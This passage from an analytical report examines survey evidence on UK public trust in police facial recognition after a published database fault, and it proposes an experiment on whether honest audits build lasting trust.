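The database fault may have contributed, but so could many other events in a gap of almost six years. In 2021 a serving London police officer murdered Sarah Everard, and in 2023 an official review found institutional racism, sexism and homophobia in the Metropolitan Police. The answers also suggest that people had lost confidence in the police rather than in the software. If the news about bias had been the main cause, comfort with the searches would probably have fallen too.

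Other surveys are even harder to compare. A 2022–23 survey of Londoners, archived in the public London Datastore, found high support for live facial recognition, but its questions were about particular uses.

| When | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,107 people, UK | Comfortable with police watchlist searches | 79% |
| 2020 | The same people | Trust police to use it responsibly | 63% |
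| 2022–23 | Londoners | Support live use to find people wanted by the courts | 82% |
| January 2025 | 3,920 people, England and Wales | Support police use | 64% |
| February 2025 | 3,216 people, UK | Comfortable with police use | 63% |
| **Fault published, December 2025** | | | |
| January 2026 | 1,001 people, England and Wales | Comfortable with police watchlist searches | Almost 80% |
| January 2026 | The same people | Trust police to use it responsibly | About 55% |
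| 2026 | Londoners | Support police use | 70% |

Support shows no sign of collapse. Ipsos' *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets*, a poll of 970 adults on 5 February 2026, also found public backing two months after the disclosure. However, Big Brother Watch's *Londoners increasingly sceptical of facial recognition technology* (2026) relays a local news report that scepticism had risen by 8% in a year. The rise is weak evidence about the effect of the database fault, because Big Brother Watch campaigns against the technology and police were using more live cameras in London over the same period.

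A published fault may also leave national trust figures unchanged because few people hear about it. In the Home Office survey, only 25% of respondents had heard a lot or a fair amount about police facial recognition of any kind. If one person in ten heard about the database fault and trust among them fell by 20 points, the national figure would fall by two points, less than the margin of error in a survey of 1,000 people.

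National averages can also hide a change in trust among the people most at risk from the database software's errors, such as Black women. The Home Office survey included 207 Black respondents, which gives a margin of error of about seven points before weighting, so even a large loss of trust in this group could be hard to detect.

The Home Office drew its sample from a standing panel of about 22,000 people, so it could put the same questions to the same respondents again and ask whether they had heard about the fault. Comparing how answers changed among those who had and those who hadn't would give a much clearer result than comparing different people six years apart. It would still be less reliable than a randomised trial, because people who follow news about police technology may differ from those who don't.

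### Whether an honest audit pays off later

People may find it easier to believe an auditor who passes a system if the same auditor has failed others. If so, a fall in trust after an honest audit is temporary, and the trust that follows has a better basis.

None of these surveys and experiments tests the argument properly, because none follows people from a bad audit to a repair and then to a good audit. The review board experiment gives a hint that people don't automatically respect a reviewer for showing independence. When the chief cleared the officer, people trusted the board 0.15 points less on average if it contradicted the chief than if it agreed. Liberals trusted the tougher board more, but moderates and conservatives trusted it less. When the chief found misconduct and the board did not, people trusted the board 0.38 points less than when the two agreed. But people were reacting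 to one decision by a board they knew nothing about, and a reputation built over many decisions could affect trust differently.

Admitting a fault may help an agency gain trust. Trust in the chief was 0.42 points higher on average when the chief found misconduct than when the chief cleared the officer. Nearly all of this gain came from Democrats, and Republicans' trust did not change detectably. A police force that announces a fault in its own cameras before an auditor or journalist does might gain similar trust from some of its critics. But the gain could be smaller, because blaming one officer is easier than admitting that the chief bought bad software.

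A direct test would not be very difficult. Researchers could describe a police force's cameras to several thousand people and randomly vary what happened next:

- no audit took place;
- an auditor passed the cameras;
- an auditor failed them, and the force repaired them and passed a second test;
- an auditor failed them, and the force carried on using them.

Several months later, the researchers would tell the same people that the auditor had passed a new system and ask whether they believed it. If the argument is right, people who had read about a failure should be more likely to believe the new pass than people who had read only about a pass. They should also trust the force that made repairs more than the one that did not. If trust depended only on whether the latest news was good, the case for publishing faults would have to be that it helps get them fixed, not that it reassures people.

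Schiff and colleagues think many police chiefs resist civilian boards partly because public trust falls after a disagreement. The same concern could lead a force to choose a friendly auditor, or to keep a bad result private until it has replaced the software. Someone other than the force should probably decide when to publish audit results, so that the public hears about faults while they still matter.
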